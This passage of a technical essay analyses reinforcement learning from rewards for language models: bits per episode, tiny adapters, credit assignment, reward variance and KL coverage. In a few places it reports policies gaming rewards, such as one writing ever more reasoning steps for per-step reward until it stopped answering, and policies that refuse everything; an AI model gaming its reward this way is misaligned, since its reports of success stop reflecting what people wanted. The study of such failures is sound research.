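where $\tau$ is the sampled episode and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the episode scored than expected. $S$ depends only on the sampled tokens and the current policy, so it contains nothing new about the reward function $R$. Everything new comes through $A$, and by the data-processing inequality

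$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

If the advantage can take only $K$ distinguishable values, an episode conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits, regardless of the response's length or the model's size. In one of Schulman's experiments, the model answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per answer, the run provided at most about 320,000 bits. At the same rate, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided at most 5.3 million bits.

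The philosopher Toby Ord compared these rates with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but pretrained models can guess much of the text that follows, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before a checker marks its answer right or wrong, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens per attempt, which would make the rate a hundred times lower still.

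Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's storage capacity by its training data, using rough figures of $10^{12}$ parameters at about 30 bits each and $10^{13}$ tokens. But Thinking Machines cites evidence that networks store only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have stored 0.2 bits per token. This is still 2,000 times the rate for a reward on a 10,000-token answer, so Ord's main point holds, though the ratio is smaller.

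The one-bit limit is also hard to reach. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Revealing the correct answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, while marking the model's own answer right or wrong provides $h(p)$ bits on average, where $h$ is the binary entropy function.

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
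| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

A model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from being marked, so right-or-wrong rewards work only once pretraining has made success reasonably common.

Much of this concerns tasks that a program can check. In preference training, responses are often only a few hundred tokens long. One bit per 500 tokens is 1/1,500 of Ord's 3 bits per token, a much smaller gap than in his examples. A reward model also gives every response a graded score, so the policy can learn from the difference between two poor answers as well as from rare successes. If the score had 256 distinguishable levels, one episode could convey up to 8 bits. Most importantly, developers can query a reward model as often as their computing budget allows, so a low rate per episode increases the computation they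 need but not the number of human labels.

Human comparisons are also more informative when their results are uncertain, but only if the uncertainty comes from what the reward model has not yet learned about people's preferences. If people are already known to be evenly divided over two responses, the next label is unpredictable but adds no information about what they prefer.

Ord notes that more detailed scores could raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Trainers can also score each step or token, as the next section discusses. In preference training, scoring every token with the same reward model may help the policy learn faster, but by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about human preferences. Only more detailed human judgements can do that, such as Meta's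 four grades of how much better one response was than the other.

### How small an update can be

If rewards convey so little, the change they make to a model should also need little space. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning could work with very few adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta froze a pretrained model's weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $z$, which a fixed random matrix $P$ spread over all the weights:

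$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest length of the trained vector $z$ that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, an earlier language model, training 200 numbers was enough for the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training was supervised. Guessing alone would achieve part of that 90%.

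Schulman's experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable product $\gamma BA$ of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the change to each matrix is the product of a single column and a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, this still means training 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the 320,000 bits that the rewards could supply. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter on both GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning as they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines also reports nearly identical training curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning in a larger mathematics run with Qwen3-8B.

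Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the most important directions of each frozen weight matrix and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the few weights of that combination, which many layers can share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question.

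The model scored 91% with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from another group's work. Against the higher baseline, the 91% score is a gain of only about 3 points, and supervised training made the model worse.

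The improvement is clearer on harder problems. The researchers also trained the same model on difficult mathematics questions and tested it on six benchmarks, two of which are shown separately below. The scores without training and with full training again come from the other group.

| Parameters trained | Average of six benchmarks | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 64.6% | 3.3% |
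| 13 | 50.1% | 74.6% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 78.0% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 78.2% | 20.0% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87% of it. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so the 13-parameter update occupies 208 bits. The GSM8K run scored 90,000 answers (four for each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes), but the model could retain at most 208 bits of information from those scores. It must already have had nearly all of the ability it needed to solve the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may mainly have learned to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions.

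Llama 3 models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. This may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All these reinforcement-learning results come from math problems with checkable answers. They show that a small effective dimension is possible in a huge output space, but they don't measure the dimension of human preferences, which may involve many more independent distinctions than solving math problems does.

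It is also unclear whether the small amount of information in rewards explains why small adapters work. If it does, richer rewards should need larger adapters. In a 2026 Stanford course report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with three kinds of reward: one per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a stronger model. Rank-1 LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three. It scored 55.0% against 55.3% for full fine-tuning with one reward per answer, and 42.7% against 42.0% with one per token. Gernitis concludes that the information content of the reward does not determine the rank needed.

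The experiment is too small to be conclusive. Each run had 100 steps of 16 answers, so one right-or-wrong reward per answer provided at most 1,600 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters. Even a run with per-token rewards had at most about 2.5 million of them. Most runs used far less than the capacity of the smallest adapter, and a test on 100 problems is too small to detect differences of a few points.

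### How many bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model

A few bits go a long way if they only have to select a behaviour that the model already has. If one in a thousand of its responses shows the desired behaviour, about 10 bits are enough to single it out, compared with 7,500 bits to spell out one 500-token response from nothing. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this more generally. They define the complexity of a task, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score $\delta$ when it can use those weights:

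$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

No algorithm can compute this minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples, and others contained the weights of an adapter. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the complexity.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The best program found for the smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6%, but nearly all of that depended on pretraining, since the best score with randomly initialised weights was 1.1%. However, another model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes, although shorter ones may exist.

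On a test of following instructions, performance peaked with programs of slightly more than $10^7$ bits, 14 to 44 times the estimated information in Meta's comparisons. This doesn't show that Meta had too few comparisons, because the bit count is an upper limit, the test covers only instructions that a program can verify, and the reference policy for Llama 2 had already learned from demonstrations.

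A few labels could in principle identify an update that can be described in a few bits, but a practical method may need many more. The search for the 208-bit update to Qwen, for example, used 90,000 rewards. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program and leave out the data and computation used to search for it.

### Whether a few relevant bits are enough

Reinforcement learning provides far fewer bits per token than pretraining, yet it can improve a pretrained model quickly. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because those few bits all concern the task. A worked solution doesn't show which of its words matter, so a model trained on it with supervised learning has to imitate all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, and features that help an answer succeed tend to appear with high rewards. Over many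 samples, these associations add up while accidental ones cancel out.

The same idea can explain why reinforcement learning needed millions of trials on Atari games but works quickly on language models. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from rewards. A pretrained one needs only a small change, and rewards identify that change more directly than next-token prediction, which mixes the signal about any one task with signals about everything else in the text. Ord instead attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its narrow focus, arguing that its few bits are enough to make a model very good at a narrow set of tasks but not at a broad range of them. If he is right, the shortage of information could matter more for a general assistant than for a mathematics model.

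Some evidence suggests that the relevance of a training signal matters more than the amount of information it carries. This would explain the scores of 91% and 83% with 13 parameters, but the two methods also learned from different text. Supervised training used solutions from a dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on its own correct answers. In Gernitis's experiment, which kept the algorithm and problems the same, one right-or-wrong mark per answer raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%, while a much denser per-token signal raised it only to 43%. This result favours relevance over quantity, because the per-token signal measured resemblance to a stronger model rather than correctness. Per-step rewards raised accuracy to 48%, but it then fell to zero because the policy learned to collect reward by writing more and more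 steps and stopped giving answers.

A relevant reward can still be a noisy guide to the right update, because one number covers every token in the response. The explanation also assumes that the reward measures what people want. A program that checks a sum against the correct answer comes close to meeting that assumption, but a reward model trained on noisy comparisons does not. Repeated sampling reinforces whatever is associated with a high score, whether or not people value it. Averaging over many episodes cancels random sampling errors but not mistakes in the reward model, which recur in every episode.

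## One score for a whole response: credit assignment and gradient noise

Even a perfect reward model gives the policy only one number for a response of hundreds of tokens. Working out which tokens earned that score is called the credit assignment problem. Chaudhari and colleagues describe writing a response as a series of choices, each among some 32,000 tokens, and warn that so many options enlarge the search enormously. But when the policy learns from sampled responses, the noise in its updates grows far more slowly than the number of possible responses.

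### The same number for every token

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The sum has a term for every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But a sampled response gives an estimate that is correct on average, however many terms the sum has. This estimator, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the estimate splits into one term per token:

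$$\hat g = R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the change that would make token $t$ more likely, and the same $R$ multiplies all $T$ changes. PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model's score is given only at the last token. PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, so without discounting, every token gets the full score.

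Suppose a model writes ten-sentence answers and gets each sentence right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The reward is the number of correct sentences, which averages 8. An answer whose only error is in its third sentence scores 9, so its advantage is +1, and the update makes all ten sentences more likely, including the wrong one. An answer with three errors scores 7, so the update makes its seven correct sentences less likely.

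Over many answers, these mistakes cancel. Answers with a false third sentence score 7.2 on average, and answers with a correct one score 8.2, so training eventually discourages the false sentence. In a single answer, though, the other nine sentences can outweigh the third. The update reinforces a false third sentence 13% of the time and discourages a correct one 26% of the time.

### How the noise grows with length

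Now suppose that a response consists of $T$ independent choices between two equally likely tokens, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each choice. Let $z_t$ be $+1$ for the better token and $-1$ for the worse one, and let the reward be $R = \mu + a\sum_j z_j$. With a logistic parameter at each position, $s_t = z_t/2$, and the estimated gradient for position $t$ is

$$\hat g_t = \frac{R\,z_t}{2} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{z_t}{2}\Big(\mu + a\sum_{j\ne t} z_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_t) = \frac{\mu^2 + a^2(T-1)}{4}$$

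The true gradient is $a/2$, and the rest of the estimate is noise. Dividing the variance by the square of the true gradient gives $\mu^2/a^2 + T - 1$, the number of responses that training must average before the typical error is as small as the gradient.

The $\mu^2$ term comes from the average reward, which doesn't measure any token's contribution. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes this term without changing the average update, because $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi\,] = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. The other term comes from the remaining $T-1$ tokens, and an ordinary baseline does not remove it.

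A learned value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, can remove some of this noise. Subtracting its prediction just before token $t$ from the final reward removes the contribution of the earlier tokens. Training can also replace the actual reward with the prediction just after token $t$, which removes the contribution of the later tokens. In the ten-sentence example, the predicted total falls from 8.4 to 7.6 at the false third sentence and rises by 0.2 at each correct one, so training penalizes the false sentence and rewards the correct ones.

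Group-relative methods such as GRPO need no value function because they compute the baseline from several responses to the same prompt. GRPO averages the rewards of the whole group, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) leaves out the response being scored. Unlike a running average over all prompts, these baselines adjust for prompt difficulty, but every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

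For 500 tokens and an average reward of $\mu = 50a$, the number of responses needed is as follows.

| Method | Noise left | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | average reward and all other tokens | 2,999 |
| Exact average as baseline | all other tokens | 499 |
| RLOO with groups of four | all other tokens, plus error in the average | 666 |
| Perfect value function before each token | later tokens | 250 on average |
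| Perfect value function before and after each token | none | 1 |

This model has about $10^{150}$ possible responses, but with a baseline, 499 are needed. The number needed grows in proportion to the response length, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially.

Even linear growth is pessimistic, because it assumes that the policy learns each position separately. If a single parameter shifts all $T$ choices in the same way, and a baseline has removed $\mu$, the estimate is $\frac{a}{2}\big(\sum_t z_t\big)^2$. Its average is $aT/2$ and its variance is $a^2T(T-1)/2$, so the ratio of the variance to the squared gradient is $2 - 2/T$. About two responses are then enough at any length. Learning a politer tone is probably closer to this case, while learning 500 unrelated facts is closer to learning each position separately. The noise in the updates therefore depends on how many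 separate things the policy has to learn, which is another form of effective dimension.

### Early doubts from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems before RLHF became common. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) called reinforcement learning unstable and compared ways of choosing baselines and shaping rewards. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) questioned whether the reward was responsible for the gains.

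Their main concern was how rarely a policy samples a good token that it considers unlikely. If each token $i$ has its own logit $\theta_i$ (the number that a softmax turns into a probability), the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. A rare token gets almost no push, however good it is. Choshen and colleagues simulated this with 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. In the real model, the correct token was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

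They also trained a full translation system and raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72. They suspected that training had merely concentrated probability on tokens the model already favoured.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward mattered when the model had more to learn. On text like the model's training data, gains were small with any reward. When they adapted a model to a new domain, plain policy gradients raised BLEU from 19.7 to 22.3, and adding an average-reward baseline raised it to 24.3. A constant reward gave no improvement. Lower-ranked tokens also moved up, particularly when sampling was more random. They noted that all these methods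 would fail on a randomly initialized model, because it would never produce a translation that earned any reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of vocabulary size more directly. Across four language pairs, reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 BLEU points with a target vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3 with 17,000 to 31,000. However, the models with small vocabularies started 1.4 to 3.2 points behind, so they had more room to improve, and they were still worse after training. A small vocabulary also doesn't shrink the set of possible translations much, since shorter pieces can form the same words.

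Their simulation separates the raw number of actions from the effective number. They copied each action many times, so the policy had thousands of outputs but only a few distinct choices. Starting the network with identical weights for identical actions made learning faster, even though those weights did not indicate which actions earned rewards. In the translation models, starting the output layer from word representations that place similar words close together also improved reinforcement learning, without changing the vocabulary.

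Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, also suspected that the number of actions made training unstable. Their method, NLPO, is a version of PPO that blocks unlikely tokens. At each step it allows only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability, under a recent copy of the policy, exceeds a threshold. They report that NLPO generally did better than PPO across seven text tasks. In writing positive film reviews, however, a 90% threshold raised the sentiment score only from PPO's 0.602 to 0.611, and tighter thresholds did worse than PPO. If tens of thousands of unlikely tokens were the main obstacle, removing them should have helped more.

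### Simple estimators on pretrained models

Developers adopted PPO for language partly because it was designed to control noisy updates. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that a pretrained model needs this control much less. They measured the next-token probabilities of a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. From the second token of a response onwards, the model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

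They then varied $\lambda$, the setting that controls how much PPO relies on its value function. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses the actual outcome, and at $\lambda = 0$ it relies on the value function's predictions. Relying on predictions reduces noise, but errors in the value function then bias the update, and averaging over more responses doesn't remove that bias. Training worked best at $\lambda = 1$ and got steadily worse as $\lambda$ fell. Turning off PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, since clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss.

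The main experiments used forum-post summaries and the HH dialogue dataset, with Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with reference summaries or the preferred answers in HH.

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned value function as baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
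| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The gap between PPO and the other methods may be exaggerated. PPO's Llama responses in the dialogue task averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests this PPO run went wrong. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative. A perfect value function would halve the noise in the simple model above, but in these experiments a learned one did no better than a running average of past rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that training can treat the entire response as one action.

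The concentration of probability is only part of the explanation. One measure of the noise from a single token is the average squared length of $s_t$ with respect to the logits, which equals $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. This is almost 1 when 32,000 tokens are equally likely, at most 0.64 when one token has 60% of the probability, and 0.5 when only two tokens are equally likely. Concentration reduces this noise only moderately. Its larger benefit is probably that good tokens turn up often enough to be reinforced, which did not happen in Choshen and colleagues' simulation.

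An earlier result conflicts with the later experiments on treating a response as a single action. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally discounted later rewards by 5% per token, so the first token of a 24-token text received about 31% of the final reward. Without discounting, PPO's sentiment score rose from 0.602 to 0.651, but the text became less natural, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) rising from 33.8 to 41.0. Discounting also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, so the difference may reflect how strongly they optimised for the reward rather than how they assigned credit. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, far smaller than the models in the later experiments.

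### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A noiseless gradient would still be of little use if it were almost zero. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues show that this happens when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write. The earlier formula for the gradient of a logit explains why. If each whole response has its own logit, then

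$$\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]\|^2 = \sum_y p_y^2\,(r_y-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y p_y\,(r_y-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This reward variance is the spread of scores among the policy's own responses. Unlike the variance of the gradient estimate, it helps training.

The main theorem covers language models that write one token at a time. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so there is no sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. If the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. It also depends on the maximum response length, the KL penalty and properties of the network.

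Ranking accuracy doesn't help, because a reward model can rank all likely responses correctly while scoring them almost identically. For policies with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a high score to one good response, which moves the policy towards that response. Best-of-N is different because it depends only on the ranking.

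To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They built five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
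|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow. With longer training, the learned rewards' advantage faded, and ArmoRM's score could start to fall.

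In its original form, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. This enlarges small differences between responses, but it also enlarges the reward model's errors, so it doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO too.

Their result complicates the argument from concentrated probabilities. A policy that concentrates its probability on a few responses likely gives less noisy updates, but if those responses are similar, their scores will be close together and learning will be slow. A larger set of likely responses could then help.

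### Scoring parts of a response

The most direct way to improve credit assignment is to ask people which part of a response is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark faulty segments and the type of fault. In the ten-sentence example, with such a label, the penalty would apply only to the third sentence. These labels also add information about people's preferences, but they take more of the annotators' time.

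Other methods spread an existing score over the tokens. Alex Chan and colleagues, in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), used the reward model's attention weights to decide each token's share. If the shares $r_t$ add up to $R$, training can credit each token with only its own share and those that come later:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \sum_{j\ge t} r_j$$

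The average gradient stays the same if each share depends only on the text up to that token. A correct closing sentence is then no longer penalized for an error near the start. In the simple model with two tokens per position, perfect shares and a suitable baseline would halve the noise, as a perfect value function before each token does, but they would not remove the noise from later tokens.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to write text instead of a number, using the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model. The model sees a prompt with a response, and learns to replace a rejected response with the one people preferred and to repeat a preferred response unchanged. During reinforcement learning, each token gets +1 as long as the policy's response matches the reward model's version. From the first difference onwards, a token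 gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 otherwise.

They also trained policies on the sum of these token scores, given as one reward at the end of the response. This separates the benefit of a better reward from the benefit of better credit assignment. GPT-4 compared each policy with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | Ordinary reward model | New reward, one total score | New reward, token by token |
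|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, 2B | 61% | 80% | 83% |
| Dialogue summaries, 7B | 54% | 78% | 81% |
| Safety, 2B | 59% | 71% | 88% |
| Safety, 7B | 60% | 64% | 81% |

On summaries, nearly all of the gain came from the new reward, and scoring individual tokens added only 3 points. On safety, token-level scores added 17 points for both models. They also made the policies less prone to refusing everything. The 2B model's usefulness score fell from −3.5 to −4.1 with token-level scores, and to −9.6 with the ordinary reward model. The reported spread around these win rates is up to 25 points either way, so the small difference on summaries may be due to chance.

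Better credit assignment cannot correct a wrong reward. Suppose a reward model overrates confident wording. With one score per response, training needs many samples to link confident words to higher scores, whereas token-level scores would identify those words immediately. Redistributing the score across tokens doesn't change its total, and the optimal policy depends only on each response's total reward. Training would therefore approach the same overconfident policy faster.

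Scoring each part can also create new errors. In Gernitis's experiment, rewarding individual reasoning steps led the policy to write more and more of them. A strong learning signal carries the same risk. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, and the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest rise in its own score with every policy. But that model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

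## How the pretrained model narrows the search

The best reply to the argument from size is that most of the $10^{2253}$ possible 500-token answers are gibberish that a pretrained model would almost never write. Preference training starts with a policy that already writes fluent text on the right subject and changes how often it gives each kind of answer, rather than searching all sequences for good ones. The difficulty then depends on how rare good answers are in the policy's output.

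### The price of a rare response

The exact solution of the RLHF objective only rescales the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero probability, however high its reward. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its theory by considering only policies whose responses the reference policy could also give. In a real language model, the softmax gives every sequence some probability unless developers cut off unlikely tokens when sampling, but most of these probabilities are so small that they are effectively zero.

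Suppose that all the responses people would be happy with have a total probability of $p$ under the reference policy. The cheapest way to give only these responses is to drop the others and scale up the good ones equally, by a factor of $1/p$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

If good responses have a total probability of one in a million under the pretrained model, a policy that always gives one must have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from that model. A policy that gives one half the time needs only 6.2 nats.

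Here $p$ is the total probability that the pretrained model assigns to all acceptable responses. Most questions have an enormous number of differently worded acceptable answers, and a pretrained model may give one of them in a tenth of its attempts. Always giving an acceptable answer then requires a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the pretrained model.

A modest advantage in reward can justify such a change. If all good responses have the same reward and all other responses have a reward that is lower by $\Delta$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 1.4 raises the probability of a good response from one in a million to about 55%.

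However, training has to find the ideal policy by sampling, and the reward model can't score a response that is never sampled. A response with probability $p$ under the reference policy takes $1/p$ attempts to sample on average, which is the exponential of the KL divergence, in nats, needed to produce it every time. A one-in-a-million response therefore takes a million attempts on average, while Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning stage used about 31,000 prompts. A response with a probability of $10^{-100}$ would require a divergence of 230 nats, but in practice it would never be sampled from the reference policy.

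### Coverage in place of the number of outputs

Theorists measure how well the reference policy covers a target policy $\pi$ with a coverage coefficient. One version is the largest ratio of their probabilities, and another is the average ratio over the target's responses:

$$C_\infty = \max_y \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

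Unlike the output coverage $\rho$, these coefficients don't count labelled responses. If the target produces only the good responses, in their original proportions, both coefficients equal $1/p$. The two can also differ widely. Suppose the target matches the reference policy except that it raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. The largest ratio is then 100,000, but the average is about 11.

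The average coefficient shows how far errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, with $\hat r$ the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the target satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r - r^*|\right] \le \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

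If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a tenth of the reference policy's responses are good, the average error is at most about 0.03, whether the model can write a hundred different responses or $10^{2253}$. If only one response in a million is good, the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful for most rewards.

This dependence on coverage is unavoidable in the worst case. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model falls short of the target by at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problems. Their analysis takes the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as given, so it does not show how many human labels a reward model needs to become that accurate.

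### Why offline methods need broader coverage

PPO and DPO aim at the same optimum but keep the policy near the reference policy in different ways. PPO samples from the current policy and penalises those samples for drifting from the reference. DPO, an offline method, learns from a fixed dataset and compares the two policies only on responses in that dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO therefore needs data with much broader coverage than PPO does.

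One counterexample for DPO has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives only two of them. Suppose that the rewards implied by the DPO policy are 0.01 too low for both of these. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives each about 9.5% less often than it should, and the missing probability goes to the third response. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards. But because the reference policy never gives the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. In a real model the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

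Song and colleagues show that DPO is safe under global coverage, which requires the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to stay below some constant for every policy and every response. That constant must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. Probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of $10^{2253}$ responses has a reference probability of $10^{-2253}$ or less, and a policy that always gave this response would have a ratio of at least $10^{2253}$. The error bound for DPO grows in proportion to this constant, so DPO may still work on long text, but the theorem can't rule out failure.

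RLHF with fresh samples needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, so policies further away don't matter.

Local coverage can still be poor, because KL divergence is an average. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 nat from the reference policy can give 1% of its probability to a response that is more than $10^{43}$ times less likely under the reference policy. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that such probability ratios are reasonably small. A later section shows how large ratios cause problems when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

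One proposed remedy, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which requires no new labels. HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO against reference summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

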